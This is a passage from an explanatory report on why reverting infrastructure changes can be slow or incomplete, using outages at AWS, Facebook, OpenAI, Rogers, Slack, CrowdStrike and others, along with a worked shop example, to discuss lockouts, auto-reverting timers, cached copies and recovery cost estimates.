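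Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that metastable failures arise when components each try to recover in a way that disrupts another, and that overload is only a symptom. In a simulated retry storm, clients sent 30 requests per time step to a server that could handle 35, and repeated any unanswered request every four steps. The system recovered after a modest surge, but after a larger one the backlog grew without limit. They also describe a gaming platform where the number of working servers kept rising and falling, a failure that someone watching only for slow responses could miss.

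### Two long restarts at AWS

S3 is AWS's file-storage service, and many other services depend on it. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2017), an engineer was investigating a slow billing system at 09:37 Pacific time on February 28, 2017. The engineer followed an established procedure to remove a few servers, but mistyped part of the command and removed many more.

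Some of those servers belonged to the index that records where every file is, and others to the system that allocates space for new files. Both systems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. Engineers regularly removed and replaced some of S3's servers, but they hadn't fully restarted either system in the larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously in that time. Restarting the index and checking that its records were intact took longer than AWS expected. Customers could read files again from 12:26, and everything was working by 13:54, more than four hours after the command.

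The delay came from an operation that had become much slower since anyone last needed it, and AWS's report describes no loop of retries. AWS changed the removal tool to work more slowly and to stop before any system falls below its minimum capacity.

A restart of Kinesis, the AWS service for streaming data such as logs, took about 12 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) explains that staff finished adding a fairly small number of front-end servers at 03:47 on November 25, 2020. These servers direct each request to the machines that hold the right stream. Each one ran a separate thread (a task that the operating system schedules) for every other front-end server, so each new server added a thread to every existing one. The additions pushed the whole fleet over the operating system's thread limit.

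The first alarms came at 05:15. Staff began removing the new servers as a precaution, but this didn't end the outage. The thread limit had prevented the existing servers from building their maps of where each stream was, so they couldn't direct requests. By 07:51 engineers knew they would probably have to restart the entire fleet.

The engineers waited to restart the servers until 09:39, when they had confirmed the cause. Until then they had mainly suspected a memory shortage, which turned out to be wrong. If they had restarted the servers with a fix for that, they would have had to restart them all again, doubling the recovery time.

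The first restarted Kinesis servers took traffic at 10:07. A server has few resources left for requests while it builds its map, and if it responds too slowly, the system may mark it as unhealthy and remove it. Staff could therefore bring back only a few hundred of the many thousands of servers each hour. Kinesis returned to normal at 22:23.

The outage also spread to Cognito, AWS's sign-in service, which sends usage data to Kinesis. Cognito's staff added capacity so that the service could hold more unsent data. This reduced errors at first, but they had risen sharply again by 07:01. Cognito recovered after staff made it less dependent on Kinesis.

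### Restarting everywhere at once

On June 12, 2025, a policy record with blank fields crashed Service Control, the program that checks requests to Google Cloud. The record reached every region within seconds and triggered a bug in code that Google had released two weeks earlier. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report.

The developers had included an off-switch for that part of the code. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had applied the switch everywhere within 40. Smaller regions began to recover first.

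In some larger regions, including us-central1, the many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database that holds the policies. Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff, which makes each copy wait longer after every failed attempt and adds a random delay so that the copies don't all retry at once. Engineers had to send some traffic to other databases and limit how quickly copies could start. Full recovery in us-central1 took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes.

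The off-switch worked as its developers intended, but a responder who judged by the smaller regions would have badly underestimated the disruption it would cause in us-central1.

### Recovery work that timed out

The AWS outage of October 2025 lasted much longer than the fault that started it. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) traces the outage to a bug that erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database service, at 23:48 Pacific time on October 19. Staff had restored the address by 02:25 the next morning.

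Meanwhile, a system called DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) had been unable to use DynamoDB. DWFM manages the physical machines behind EC2, AWS's rented servers. It has to renew a lease on each machine every few minutes, and EC2 can't start a new server on a machine without a lease. Servers already running stayed healthy, but leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours.

DWFM tried to renew all of them at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. DWFM made no progress even though DynamoDB was working again, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

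AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers carefully tried several remedies. At 04:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting selected DWFM machines, which emptied the queues. Losing the queued work did little harm here because DWFM could request the leases again, and it had all of them by 05:28.

The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to new servers. That system was running late from 06:21, so customers' new servers could start without a working network connection. Load balancers began using some of these servers before their network settings had arrived, and the servers alternately failed and passed health checks. This caused automatic failover to take working capacity out of service until engineers disabled it at 09:36. Network settings were arriving on time again by 10:36, and engineers removed the last limits on EC2 requests at 13:50. Restoring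 the address had taken 2 hours 37 minutes, and EC2 needed another 11 hours 25 minutes to recover fully.

### Cloudflare's quick reversal

Cloudflare's outage of December 5, 2025, also began with a change that looked safe, but it ended about a minute after engineers reversed the change.

Cloudflare was increasing the amount of each web request that its security software could inspect from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte, which an internal testing tool couldn't handle. Cloudflare explains that customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so engineers turned it off with a "killswitch", a setting that disables a security rule. They had used the killswitch in several earlier incidents, and they followed the written procedure.

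But they had never used it on this type of rule. The software skipped the rule as intended, then looked for the rule's result, which didn't exist. The bug had been there for years, like the unused code at Knight Capital. The setting spread across the whole network within about a minute, and affected customers' sites returned errors for nearly every request. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was normal at 09:12.

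Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that this was a logic error and not an overload, although engineers had turned off the testing tool because of its size limit. The lack of an overload probably explains the quick recovery. Cloudflare's report mentions no restarts, empty caches or backlog, so once the old setting was back, the software could handle the next request normally.

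The same system spread both the mistake and the correction in seconds. Cloudflare plans to release such settings gradually, with health checks along the way. That should limit the harm from a bad setting, but it could delay urgent security fixes. The company will also need a way to reverse a setting faster than it releases one.

### Bringing a service back gradually

The shop can avoid some of these problems by restarting in stages. Suppose it splits its cache into 20 equal parts and restarts one at a time. While one part is empty, the database receives the usual 5% of requests plus one-twentieth of the other 95%, or 9.75%. That is 195 queries a second, which the database can handle. If the cache had only four parts, the load would be 575 queries a second, which is too many.

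A staggered restart is slow. If each part needs ten minutes to refill, the whole job takes 3 hours 20 minutes, and any fault the restart was meant to fix continues on the parts that are still waiting. This method therefore works well for a routine update but poorly for an urgent fault, such as one that charges customers twice.

Admission limits let in only as many requests as the system can handle. If the shop's whole cache is empty, the shop could start by admitting 300 requests a second, which the database can answer, and raise the limit as the cache fills. At first, 1,700 of every 2,000 requests would get a "please try again" page. These deliberate failures are hard to defend to a manager who can see that the servers are running.

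A limit can also apply to how long requests wait. The service with 540,000 waiting requests could discard any that had waited more than ten seconds and return to normal almost immediately. This is sensible for page views, since the customers have already left, but not for payments.

Choosing the right limit is difficult. Huang and colleagues found that companies reduced load in more than half of their cases, often without knowing how much they needed to cut, which prolonged some outages. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using mathematical models and simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable. AWS plans to set the limit automatically for the system that sends network settings, based on the length of that system's queue.

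Google Cloud held traffic back for hours after a power failure at a British data centre in October 2026. Google Cloud (2026) reports that work moved to neighbouring data centres and overloaded them. Power was back in the affected halls by 08:20 local time, but many storage devices had shut down abruptly and needed to recover. Engineers chose not to restart services that would slow the recovery, and began readmitting traffic gradually at 11:45.

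Retries need limits too. Farahbakhsh and colleagues say backoff would have ended the simulated retry storm, but it makes some clients wait longer than necessary. They prefer to have the server answer original requests before retries, which avoids that delay. The server then needs a reliable way to distinguish retries from original requests, and a customer who reloads a page may look like a new visitor.

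Cache warming means filling a cache before customers use it. If the shop has 100,000 pages and prices to load and its database can handle 200 extra queries a second, warming takes about eight minutes. The shop needs somewhere else to send customers in the meantime. It could use the old cache, but then it needs enough memory for both. Loading a saved copy from disk would be faster, but the copy might contain outdated prices.

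AWS chose a more expensive solution for Kinesis, moving the maps to a separate group of servers. Restarting a front-end server should then no longer require rebuilding its map, but AWS has another group of servers to run and will eventually have to restart those too.

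## How can a fix cut off the access needed to reverse it?

A change can break the network, login service, name lookup or control plane that staff need to reverse it. They then can't deliver the undo command, even if it takes only a second to type. In December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers could quickly reverse their faulty setting because the system that sends out settings was still working.

### A firewall rule that locks out its author

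A firewall controls which connections may enter or leave a network. Suppose the kitchenware shop's eastern data centre is receiving thousands of suspicious connections. The responder, working from the office, adds a rule that blocks everything except customers' web traffic. The suspicious connections stop, but the rule also blocks the connections staff use to log in.

The responder now faces a loop, in which each arrow means "requires":

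delete the rule → open the firewall's settings → log in → connect through the firewall → delete the rule

Adding the rule cuts off the responder's access to the firewall, which in planning terms removes a precondition for deleting the rule. The change looks like R1 because the responder has the old settings and permission to restore them, but it becomes R3 once somebody has to drive to the data centre to undo it.

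### Facebook's lost backbone

On October 4, 2021, Facebook was doing routine maintenance on its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. According to Facebook (2021), a command that an engineer issued to assess available capacity took down every backbone connection. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

The failure then spread to DNS. Facebook's DNS servers were at smaller sites and announced their addresses to the rest of the internet through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange routes for traffic. A DNS server withdrew its announcement if it lost contact with the data centres. This is sensible when one site has a bad connection, because other sites can answer instead. But with the whole backbone down, all the sites withdrew their announcements, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though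 they were still running.

Engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the usual network, and many of their tools for investigating outages had stopped working without DNS. Facebook's out-of-band access, a separate route into its equipment, was also down, and Facebook didn't explain why in its account. One reader on a network operators' mailing list, NANOG (2021), asked whether the separate route had also depended on DNS.

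Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres. The buildings are hard to enter, and the routers are hard to modify even on site, so the engineers needed extra time to get secure access before they could confirm the cause and restore the backbone. They brought services back gradually to avoid a surge of traffic.

The Facebook outage lasted about six hours, according to Richard (2022). The title of Richard's talk, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, suggests that the command was a drain, which is usually one of the easiest repairs to reverse. *Communications of the ACM* reports that the exact command and the bug remain uncertain, and that Facebook declined to add to its published account.

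### OpenAI's overloaded control plane

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters managed by Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across a group of machines. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) reports that the company installed a new monitoring program on all of these clusters on December 11, 2024. The program made every machine send requests to its cluster's control plane that took a lot of computing resources to process, and larger clusters needed more for each request.

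If each machine adds load in proportion to the number of machines in the cluster, the total load grows with the square of that number. A cluster of 5,000 machines has 100 times as many machines as a cluster of 50, but its control plane would receive 10,000 times the load. OpenAI had tried the program on a test cluster and seen no problem.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) points out that programs normally keep running when the Kubernetes control plane fails, though staff can't change anything. But OpenAI's programs found each other through DNS, which needed the control plane. Each machine kept copies of recent lookups, so the programs kept working until those copies expired over the next 20 minutes. This delay hid the fault while the installation spread. The machines then had to look up every name again, which added to the load.

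The installation ran from 14:51 to 15:20 Pacific time. The first alerts came at 15:13, and by 15:16, when customers began to notice problems, engineers had identified the cause. They only needed to remove the monitoring program, but the command had to go through the control plane, which was too overloaded to accept it.

Engineers simultaneously tried three ways to regain access. They shrank the clusters so that fewer machines sent requests, blocked network access to the control plane's administrative interface to stop new resource-intensive requests, and gave the control plane's servers more resources. These measures freed enough capacity to remove the program, though OpenAI doesn't say which helped most. The first cluster recovered at 16:36, 80 minutes after engineers had identified the cause, and the last at 19:38. Some clusters took longer because their programs all tried to download files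 at the same time.

### When repair traffic shares the failed network

A failure can also slow engineers down without locking them out. At 11:45 Pacific time on June 2, 2019, Google's maintenance software mistakenly stopped the programs that control its network in several locations. The network ran without them for several minutes, then lost some of its routes, and the remaining links became congested (Google Cloud, 2019).

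Engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their tools had to compete with other traffic for the congested links. Their backup plans included travelling to secure facilities and lowering the priority of less important traffic, both of which took time. They found the cause at 13:01. Restarting the control programs wasn't enough, because stopping them all had erased configuration data that staff then had to rebuild. Full service returned at 16:10. Google planned to store the configuration so that it would survive another shutdown, and expected this to make recovery about ten times faster.

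Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, lost much more of its access. At 04:43 Eastern time on July 8, 2022, its staff deleted a filter from some of its routers. Those routers then sent the network's core routers more routing information than they could handle. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for the Canadian regulator, found that the core routers crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service.

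Rogers staff normally repaired equipment through a management network, but it ran over the core network that had failed. Most of their own phones and internet connections also relied on that core. Rogers took nearly five hours to send SIM cards from other operators to its remote sites.

Besides losing access to the controls, Rogers's engineers couldn't see the failed routers' error logs, which is partly why they took about 14 hours to find the cause. They had also made several changes that night, so it was hard to decide which one to roll back. At first they concentrated on the routers that had crashed instead of the ones that were flooding them. OpenAI's engineers, by contrast, knew almost immediately what they needed to undo.

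Rogers's risk-scoring software had rated the change low-risk because earlier stages of the same upgrade had gone well. Those successes were no evidence that staff could still reach the routers if this stage went badly.

### A separate way in

If a fix cuts off staff's usual access, they can still get in to reverse it through a separate management network that doesn't depend on the one they are repairing. The management network has its own cables and routers and connects to each device's console port, a socket that lets staff send commands directly to the device. Rogers has since built such a network, which at some sites reaches the consoles over other companies' lines.

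The shop could do this more cheaply by connecting a cellular modem to the eastern firewall's console port. The modem's SIM card should come from a different company than the data centre's internet connection, since a shop that bought both from Rogers would have lost both. The responder should also keep the modem's IP address on paper in case DNS is down.

Facebook's outage shows that a second route can fail along with the first. The shop could test its modem by having staff try to use it while they are cut off from the main network, DNS and the login service. Rogers held incident drills before its outage, but they didn't reveal that its operations centre had no backup connection. Xona Partners recommends drills that go beyond discussing a scenario.

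Even a working modem won't help if the firewall checks the responder's password with a login service it can't reach. Companies therefore keep emergency ("break-glass") credentials outside the main login system. The shop could create an account on the firewall itself and keep the password in a safe. An alert on each use would discourage misuse, and staff could change the password afterwards.

OpenAI had no guaranteed emergency access to its control plane and promised to create it. A password alone wouldn't have been enough, because the servers were too busy to process the command to undo the change. Operators have to reserve server capacity for administrators before an overload begins.

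InfoQ (2026) reports that circular dependencies also slowed Cloudflare's response to past outages. Cloudflare has since finished revising its emergency procedures.

Attackers could also use any extra way in. Facebook acknowledged that its security measures had slowed its recovery but still considered them worthwhile, because it benefits from them every day and expects such outages to be rare. The shop might decide differently if its nearest engineer lives two hours from the data centre.

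### Changes that reverse themselves

The responder can also set the firewall to apply the new rule temporarily and restore the old settings unless the responder confirms the change in time. The firewall can then reverse a mistake even if the new rule blocks the responder's commands.

Enns (2011), in *NETCONF Protocol*, a standard for managing network devices, sets the default waiting time at ten minutes. Juniper's *Commit the Configuration*, a guide to the company's network equipment, gives the same default. With a ten-minute timer, the shop's afternoon might go like this:

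| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The responder applies the rule. The firewall keeps the old settings and starts the timer. |
| 14:01 | The responder tries to log in again and fails. |
| 14:02 to 14:09 | The responder can neither confirm nor cancel the change, and waits. |
| 14:10 | The firewall restores the old settings. Staff can log in again, but the suspicious connections return. |
| 14:13 | The responder applies a corrected rule that lets the office in, with a new timer. |
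| 14:15 | The responder logs in through a new connection and places a test order. |
| 14:18 | Both checks have worked, so the responder confirms the rule five minutes before the timer would run out. |

The mistake locks staff out for ten minutes, and nobody has to drive to the site to fix it. Under Enns's standard, the firewall would normally restore the old settings sooner if it detected that the responder's session had ended. But a blocked connection may stop carrying traffic without appearing to end, in which case the firewall restores the settings only when the timer runs out.

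When a device reverses any change that isn't confirmed before a timer runs out, a shorter timer undoes a mistake sooner but leaves less time for checks. In NANOG's *junos config commit question*, a network operator describes setting the device's timer to five minutes and an egg timer to three, as a reminder to confirm. Without the egg timer, the operator forgets, and the device reverses a good change.

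A timer that automatically reversed changes on Facebook's backbone routers might have ended its outage without a visit to the data centres, but only if the routers could have reversed the command themselves, and the command has not been disclosed. Rogers had not configured automatic reversal on its routers, and Xona Partners says it is unclear whether doing so would have helped. Restoring the filter would have stopped the flood of routing information but might not have revived core routers that had already crashed.

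### When the timer doesn't help

Some faults appear only after the responder has confirmed the change. Suppose the corrected rule also prevents the shop's login service from fetching the list of current staff. The service last fetched the list at 14:00 and keeps its copy for an hour, so the responder's test login at 14:15 succeeds. At 15:00 the copy expires and nobody can log in. The timer can no longer undo the rule, because it stopped when the responder confirmed the change at 14:18. OpenAI's cached names could have delayed the effects of its fault in the same way, until after a ten-minute timer had ended. A two-hour timer would give the shop's fault time to appear before the responder had to confirm the rule, but it would also leave staff locked out for two hours after a mistake like the first one.

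The saved settings may also be out of date. Cisco's *Configuration Replace and Configuration Rollback* (2011) describes a rollback that returns a device to a saved file and removes every change made since. Suppose the shop's file dates from Friday, and on Saturday morning a colleague changed the firewall so the shop could reach its payment company's new address. Going back to Friday's file would restore the staff's access but stop customers from paying.

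Saving the settings just before the change protects the colleague's morning work, but not changes the colleague makes while the timer is running. Enns warns that automatic reversal can remove those changes, and strongly recommends locking the settings first so that nobody else can edit them. Some devices load a separate start-up file when they restart, so if nobody copies the confirmed rule into that file, a restart weeks later will bring back the old settings.

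The responder may also confirm the change too soon. The operator with the egg timer presses Enter to check that the session still responds. But many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so an open session may keep working when nobody can start another. Juniper's *Confirmed-commit from Junos Space Network Management Platform* describes management software that sends its confirmation request immediately after the change. This can show that the software still has a connection to the device, but not that customers can reach the shop. A script or AI agent that applies a rule and confirms it in the next line has the same weakness.

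A colleague could confirm the rule by accident. On Juniper's equipment, an ordinary command to save and activate settings counts as confirmation, so activating an unrelated change at 14:05 might make the faulty rule permanent while its author is still locked out.

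## Why do some effects remain after a change has been reverted?

A revert that completes immediately can still leave some of the change's effects in place, because it reaches only the systems the operator controls. By then, a wrong address, price or file may have spread to other companies' caches and to machines that have installed a copy. The operator's own software may have used it to calculate other records, and people or outside systems may have acted on it.

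### Caches that other companies run

The kitchenware shop's customers look up its DNS name through a resolver, a server that usually belongs to their internet provider or to a company such as Google. The resolver fetches the shop's record and keeps a copy. *Serving Stale Data to Improve DNS Resiliency* (Lawrence, Kumari and Sood) defines each record's time-to-live (TTL) as the number of seconds a resolver may keep the record before consulting the source again, and recommends that resolvers cap the TTL at seven days.

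Suppose the shop's record has a TTL of 24 hours. A responder enters a wrong address at 12:00 and corrects it at 12:10. A resolver that fetched the record at 11:00 keeps the right address until 11:00 the next day, so it never picks up the mistake. A resolver that fetched it at 12:09 sends customers to the wrong address until 12:09 the next day, and the shop has no command that removes that copy.

If busy resolvers renew their copies at times spread evenly over the day, about 0.7% of them (10 minutes out of 1,440) fetch the wrong address and keep it for 24 hours. With a TTL of five minutes, they would all fetch it but have the right one again by 12:15. Either way, resolvers hold the wrong address for an average of about ten minutes each. But the long TTL cuts off customers of a few providers for a whole day, while the shop's own staff probably see the right address and can't reproduce the problem.

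A resolver may also keep a record past its TTL if it can't reach the source to renew it. Lawrence and colleagues suggest a limit of one to three extra days.

### Slack's rollback

In September 2021, the workplace messaging service Slack had a 24-hour outage because DNS resolvers kept a record that Slack had withdrawn. Slack was trying to turn on DNSSEC, an extension that lets resolvers detect forged DNS answers. The owner of a domain signs its records with a key, and the parent domain, in this case .com, publishes a DS record that identifies the key. A resolver that checks signatures and has the DS record rejects any answer without a valid signature.

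Slack's *The Case of the Recursive Resolvers* describes two earlier attempts that month. Both times, engineers signed slack.com, heard of connection problems, and turned signing off again before publishing the DS record. Neither rollback did any harm.

On September 30, Slack's engineers signed the domain, watched it for three hours and then published the DS record. Some customers soon reported that they couldn't connect. Slack found only later that the cause was a bug in how AWS's DNS service handled wildcard records, which answer for many names at once. The engineers withdrew the DS record, but after nearly an hour the error rate hadn't changed. They then turned off signing to return to the last configuration that had worked, and the outage became much worse.

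The .com domain sets a 24-hour cache time for DS records, and Slack can't change it. Slack's engineers had believed, on expert advice, that resolvers never cached these records. Resolvers that still had the DS record required signatures that Slack no longer supplied, so they rejected every lookup for slack.com. AWS's web console warns users before they turn off signing, but Slack made the change through Terraform and missed the warning.

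Slack asked internet providers and resolver operators to clear their cached copies of the record, and used Google's and Cloudflare's public pages to clear theirs. In reply to Tinka (2021), whose network was also affected, another operator reported clearing its cache as soon as Slack fixed the problem. But many companies and small providers run their own resolvers, and Slack couldn't contact them all. Most customers could connect again within hours, but users of some smaller resolvers had to wait for the record to expire. The outage affected less than 1% of Slack's online users.

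Engineers considered signing the domain again. Slack's account is inconsistent about whether this would have helped. It first suggests that signing again might have helped, then concludes that it would have made no difference because AWS would have generated a different key.

The safe order in AWS's *Disabling DNSSEC signing* is to remove the DS record, wait until it has expired from every resolver's cache, and only then stop signing. Slack would have had to leave the original, smaller fault in place for up to a day. That would have been the better choice, though it is hard to wait that long when customers can't connect and nobody knows why.

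### Machines that have installed a copy

A cached DNS record expires by itself, but an installed file stays until something replaces it, and replacing it may be impossible if the file has stopped the machine from working.

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it sent Windows machines a file of new detection rules at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, and withdrew it at 05:27. Machines that came online after the withdrawal were safe. On the others, Windows crashed because one of the new rules read a 21st input value when the software supplied only 20.

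CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that part of the software loads early in startup to catch malware that also starts early. A machine with the bad file could therefore crash on every restart before it could download the corrected one. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to plug machines into a wired network before restarting them, because the machines would get online faster than over Wi-Fi.

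If that failed, someone had to repair the machine individually, for example by starting it in recovery mode and deleting the file. Microsoft provided a tool that ran the repair from a USB drive. Machines with encrypted disks often needed a recovery key as well, and TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that some organisations couldn't access their keys because of the outage.

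Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on July 22. By CrowdStrike's count, the number of its Windows installations online was back to more than 97% of the pre-update level by July 24 and about 99% by July 29.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the number of machines online took nearly 11 more days, about 200 times as long, to return to 99% of its earlier level. The share of crashed machines that had recovered by then may have been lower, because the 99% includes machines that never crashed. However, the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% may have been close to normal.

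Withdrawing the file took the same effort however many machines had received it, but the manual work grew with the number of machines that needed repair. If only one in ten of the 8.5 million machines had needed 15 minutes of manual work, the total would have been more than 200,000 hours.

Outdated copies installed on devices can cause problems even when a central change is planned and correct. On October 11, 2026, the root of the DNS switched to a new signing key that had been public for 21 months. In *ASUS missed the key*, Niiranen (2026) found that a one-year-old router with the manufacturer's latest software still trusted only the old key. The router rejected valid DNS answers, so some websites loaded without their images.

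### One wrong price

A mistake can also spread through the operator's own records. Suppose a script changes the price of the shop's copper pan from £120 to £12 at 10:00, and a colleague corrects it at 10:20. By then, 40 customers have each bought one. The stock program, which reacts to fast sales, has ordered 200 more from the supplier. A newsletter advertising the pan at £12 has gone to 5,000 subscribers.

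Because restoring the whole database would erase later work, as rollbacks did in Waghmare and Sufi's tests, staff have to trace where the wrong price went and deal with each effect separately:

| Effect | Restore, compensate or neither | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| The pan's price in the database | Restore | Write £120 back |
| Monday's sales report, if nobody has seen it | Restore | Correct the orders, then run the report again |
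| The 40 paid orders | Compensate | Honour the price, or cancel the orders and refund the customers |
| Invoices for any cancelled orders | Compensate | Issue credit notes, which leave the originals in the accounts |
| The 200 extra pans | Compensate, if the supplier agrees | Cancel the purchase or return the pans, perhaps for a fee |
| Newsletters that subscribers have read | Neither | Send a correction, which can't make anyone forget the offer |

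Honouring the price costs the shop £4,320 (40 × £108) but leaves the invoices correct. Cancelling avoids that loss but creates more work and angers some customers.

If staff fix the report before the orders, the next run will bring the wrong figures back. They also need to know which records the wrong price affected. They can easily find the affected orders if each order stores the price charged and the time of sale, but they can't tell from a monthly total that 40 of the sales in it were made at the wrong price.

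Once a manager has acted on the report, it effectively belongs in a different row of the table. If the manager reads on Tuesday that pans bring in little money and cancels their advertising, correcting the report won't recover the sales lost that week.

### A secret that has left the company

Suppose the responder, while fixing the checkout, pastes the password for the shop's payment company into a chat that includes outside contractors. The responder deletes the message a minute later, but by then it may have appeared on a dozen phones and in notification emails, and anyone who saw it could have copied it. The shop can't check all those places, so it can't be sure the password is still secret.

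GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains that a password removed from public code can survive in other people's clones and forks, and in cached pages. The owner can't clean those clones. A colleague who pushes from an old clone can put the password back, and anyone who compares an old clone with the cleaned repository can find what the owner removed.

GitHub therefore advises the owner to cancel or replace the password first, and says this may be enough. Once the old password stops working, every copy of it is useless for new logins, including copies the shop doesn't know about.

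Replacing a leaked password doesn't reverse anything that someone did with it. A stranger who had a shop's password for an hour may have downloaded the customer list or created a second login, which will keep working. Some services also leave existing sessions open after a password change. Replacing a leaked encryption key protects only data encrypted with the new key, and anyone who has the old key and copied the old files can still read them. The shop's own programs will fail if staff forget to give them the new password.

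Waghmare and Sufi's R4 label for disclosure is therefore right even for a password that staff can replace in five minutes. Replacing the password removes most of the future value of the disclosed one, but no similar step exists for a customer's address or medical history.

### The time until the last uncontrolled copy

Before making a change, a responder can estimate how long a mistake in it would last in copies outside the company's control. For the shop's DNS record, this is the ten minutes before the correction plus the 24-hour TTL, or 24 hours 10 minutes. For CrowdStrike's file it was more than ten days, and for the newsletter there is no limit. A revert can remove everything until the first such copy gets out, so it helps to delay the first copy as well as to shorten how long copies last.

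Shorter cache lifetimes (TTLs) are the easiest way to make the effects of a bad DNS record end sooner after it is reverted. Dukhovni and Sood, in *Reducing default DS TTLs for Faster Failure Recovery*, argue for them on behalf of Google's public resolver, so that domain owners can recover from a bad DS record in less than a day. Massar (2021), in *Lower TTLs for NS and DS records in reverse DNS delegations*, supported cutting the TTL to one hour for one set of DS records. With a one-hour TTL, most resolvers would have dropped Slack's DS record by the time its engineers turned off signing.

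The operator has to shorten the TTL well before the change. If the shop plans to change its address at noon on Saturday, it needs to cut its TTL from 24 hours to five minutes by Friday morning. If it waits until Saturday morning, many resolvers will still have the copy with the long TTL at noon. AWS's *Enabling DNSSEC signing and establishing a chain of trust* similarly tells owners that, before turning on signing, they should shorten how long resolvers remember that a name doesn't exist.

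Short TTLs increase traffic, since a busy resolver that renewed a record once a day would have to renew it 288 times with a five-minute TTL. They also make it less likely that a resolver will have an old, correct copy to use when new data is wrong. On May 5, 2026, DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain, began distributing incorrect signatures at 21:57 and didn't start sending correct data until 00:08, according to its *Technical issue with .de domains resolved* (2026). Resolvers that checked signatures rejected new answers for all .de domains. Cloudflare's *When DNSSEC goes wrong* reports that its resolver could still answer many lookups from old copies. A sensible compromise is to keep TTLs long normally and shorten them around a risky change.

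Releasing an update in stages limits how many machines have a bad copy by the time someone notices the fault. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind, but its rule files didn't go through those stages. It now sends rule files to larger and larger groups, waiting after each one, and lets customers choose when to receive them. If the July file had gone to 1% of the affected machines first, with a two-hour wait, about 85,000 would have received it before CrowdStrike withdrew it. Those machines would still have needed repair, and the other customers would have waited longer for protection against new attacks.

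Some changes can't be made in stages. An owner can turn on DNSSEC only for a whole domain, so Slack couldn't test it on part of slack.com. It turned DNSSEC on for its other domains first, and they all kept working, but unlike slack.com, none of them had a wildcard record.

Delaying publication keeps the copies inside the company for longer. If the shop holds each newsletter for 30 minutes before sending it, the colleague who corrects the pan's price at 10:20 can also correct the newsletter. The stock program could also hold unusually large purchases until a buyer has looked at them. A hold helps only if someone is likely to notice the mistake before it ends, and customers won't accept every delay. Someone who has just paid £120 expects a confirmation within a minute or two.

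## How is the cost of undoing measured before it has to be paid?

A responder who has minutes to decide on a failover has no time to estimate the cost of undoing a wrong one, so someone has to estimate it beforehand and test the estimate while nothing is broken. Some of the vocabulary comes from continuity planning, which prepares organisations for fires, floods and power cuts.

### The two recovery targets

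*Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines the recovery time objective (RTO) as the longest a system can be down before the effect on other systems and the organisation's work becomes unacceptable. It defines the recovery point objective (RPO) as the moment before the disruption to which the organisation can recover its data. With an RTO of two hours and an RPO of fifteen minutes, a shop that fails at noon should be selling again by 14:00 and should still have every order placed before 11:45.

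The guide's first edition had a single limit on downtime. The 2010 revision separates the recovery time objective (RTO), which applies to a system, from the maximum tolerable downtime, which applies to the work the system supports. If the kitchenware shop can go four hours without dispatching anything, and staff need 90 minutes to catch up once the database is back, the database's RTO can't be more than two and a half hours.

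Faster recovery costs more to prepare, so managers have to weigh that cost against the cost of downtime. The cheapest choice is the recovery time at which the sum of the two costs is lowest, and it also depends on how often the system fails. NIST plots the two costs as curves and recommends the point where they cross, which may not be the cheapest.

Both numbers are targets. NIST lets an organisation set an RTO it cannot yet meet, and tells it to document the gap and plan how to close it. NIST's wording makes it less clear that the RPO is a target, because "can be recovered" sounds like a fact about the backups. A shop can write an RPO of fifteen minutes in its plan while backing up every four hours. If each backup takes half an hour to finish, the shop could lose four and a half hours of orders.

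A recovery time objective (RTO) may also exclude the failure that people most fear. In *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness*, Hardson-Hurley, Delinger and Pham (2022) describe the RTO as the recovery time that their employer, Dropbox, promises its customers. Dropbox based it on failures that staff could see coming, while the main site in San Jose was still running. A sudden loss was much harder to handle because the copies elsewhere were always slightly behind. An RTO should therefore state which kind of failure it covers.

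### An estimate for one action

To estimate the undo cost of a particular action, add three amounts:

undo cost = (minutes to notice + decide + execute + settle) × loss per minute
+ value of lost writes
+ chance that the undo fails × cost of the fallback

"Settle" is the time after the undo command when caches refill and replicas catch up. Lost writes are orders and other records that the undo discards. The fallback is what staff do if the undo fails, such as rebuilding the database from a backup and compensating customers.

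Take an invented retailer, much larger than the kitchenware shop, that loses $1,000 for every minute of disruption. It is comparing a database failover with a flag change:

| | Failover | Flag change |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes until service is normal | 90 | 2 |
| Loss at $1,000 a minute | $90,000 | $2,000 |
| Lost orders | $30,000 | None |
| Chance of failure × fallback | 2% × $2 million = $40,000 | Negligible |
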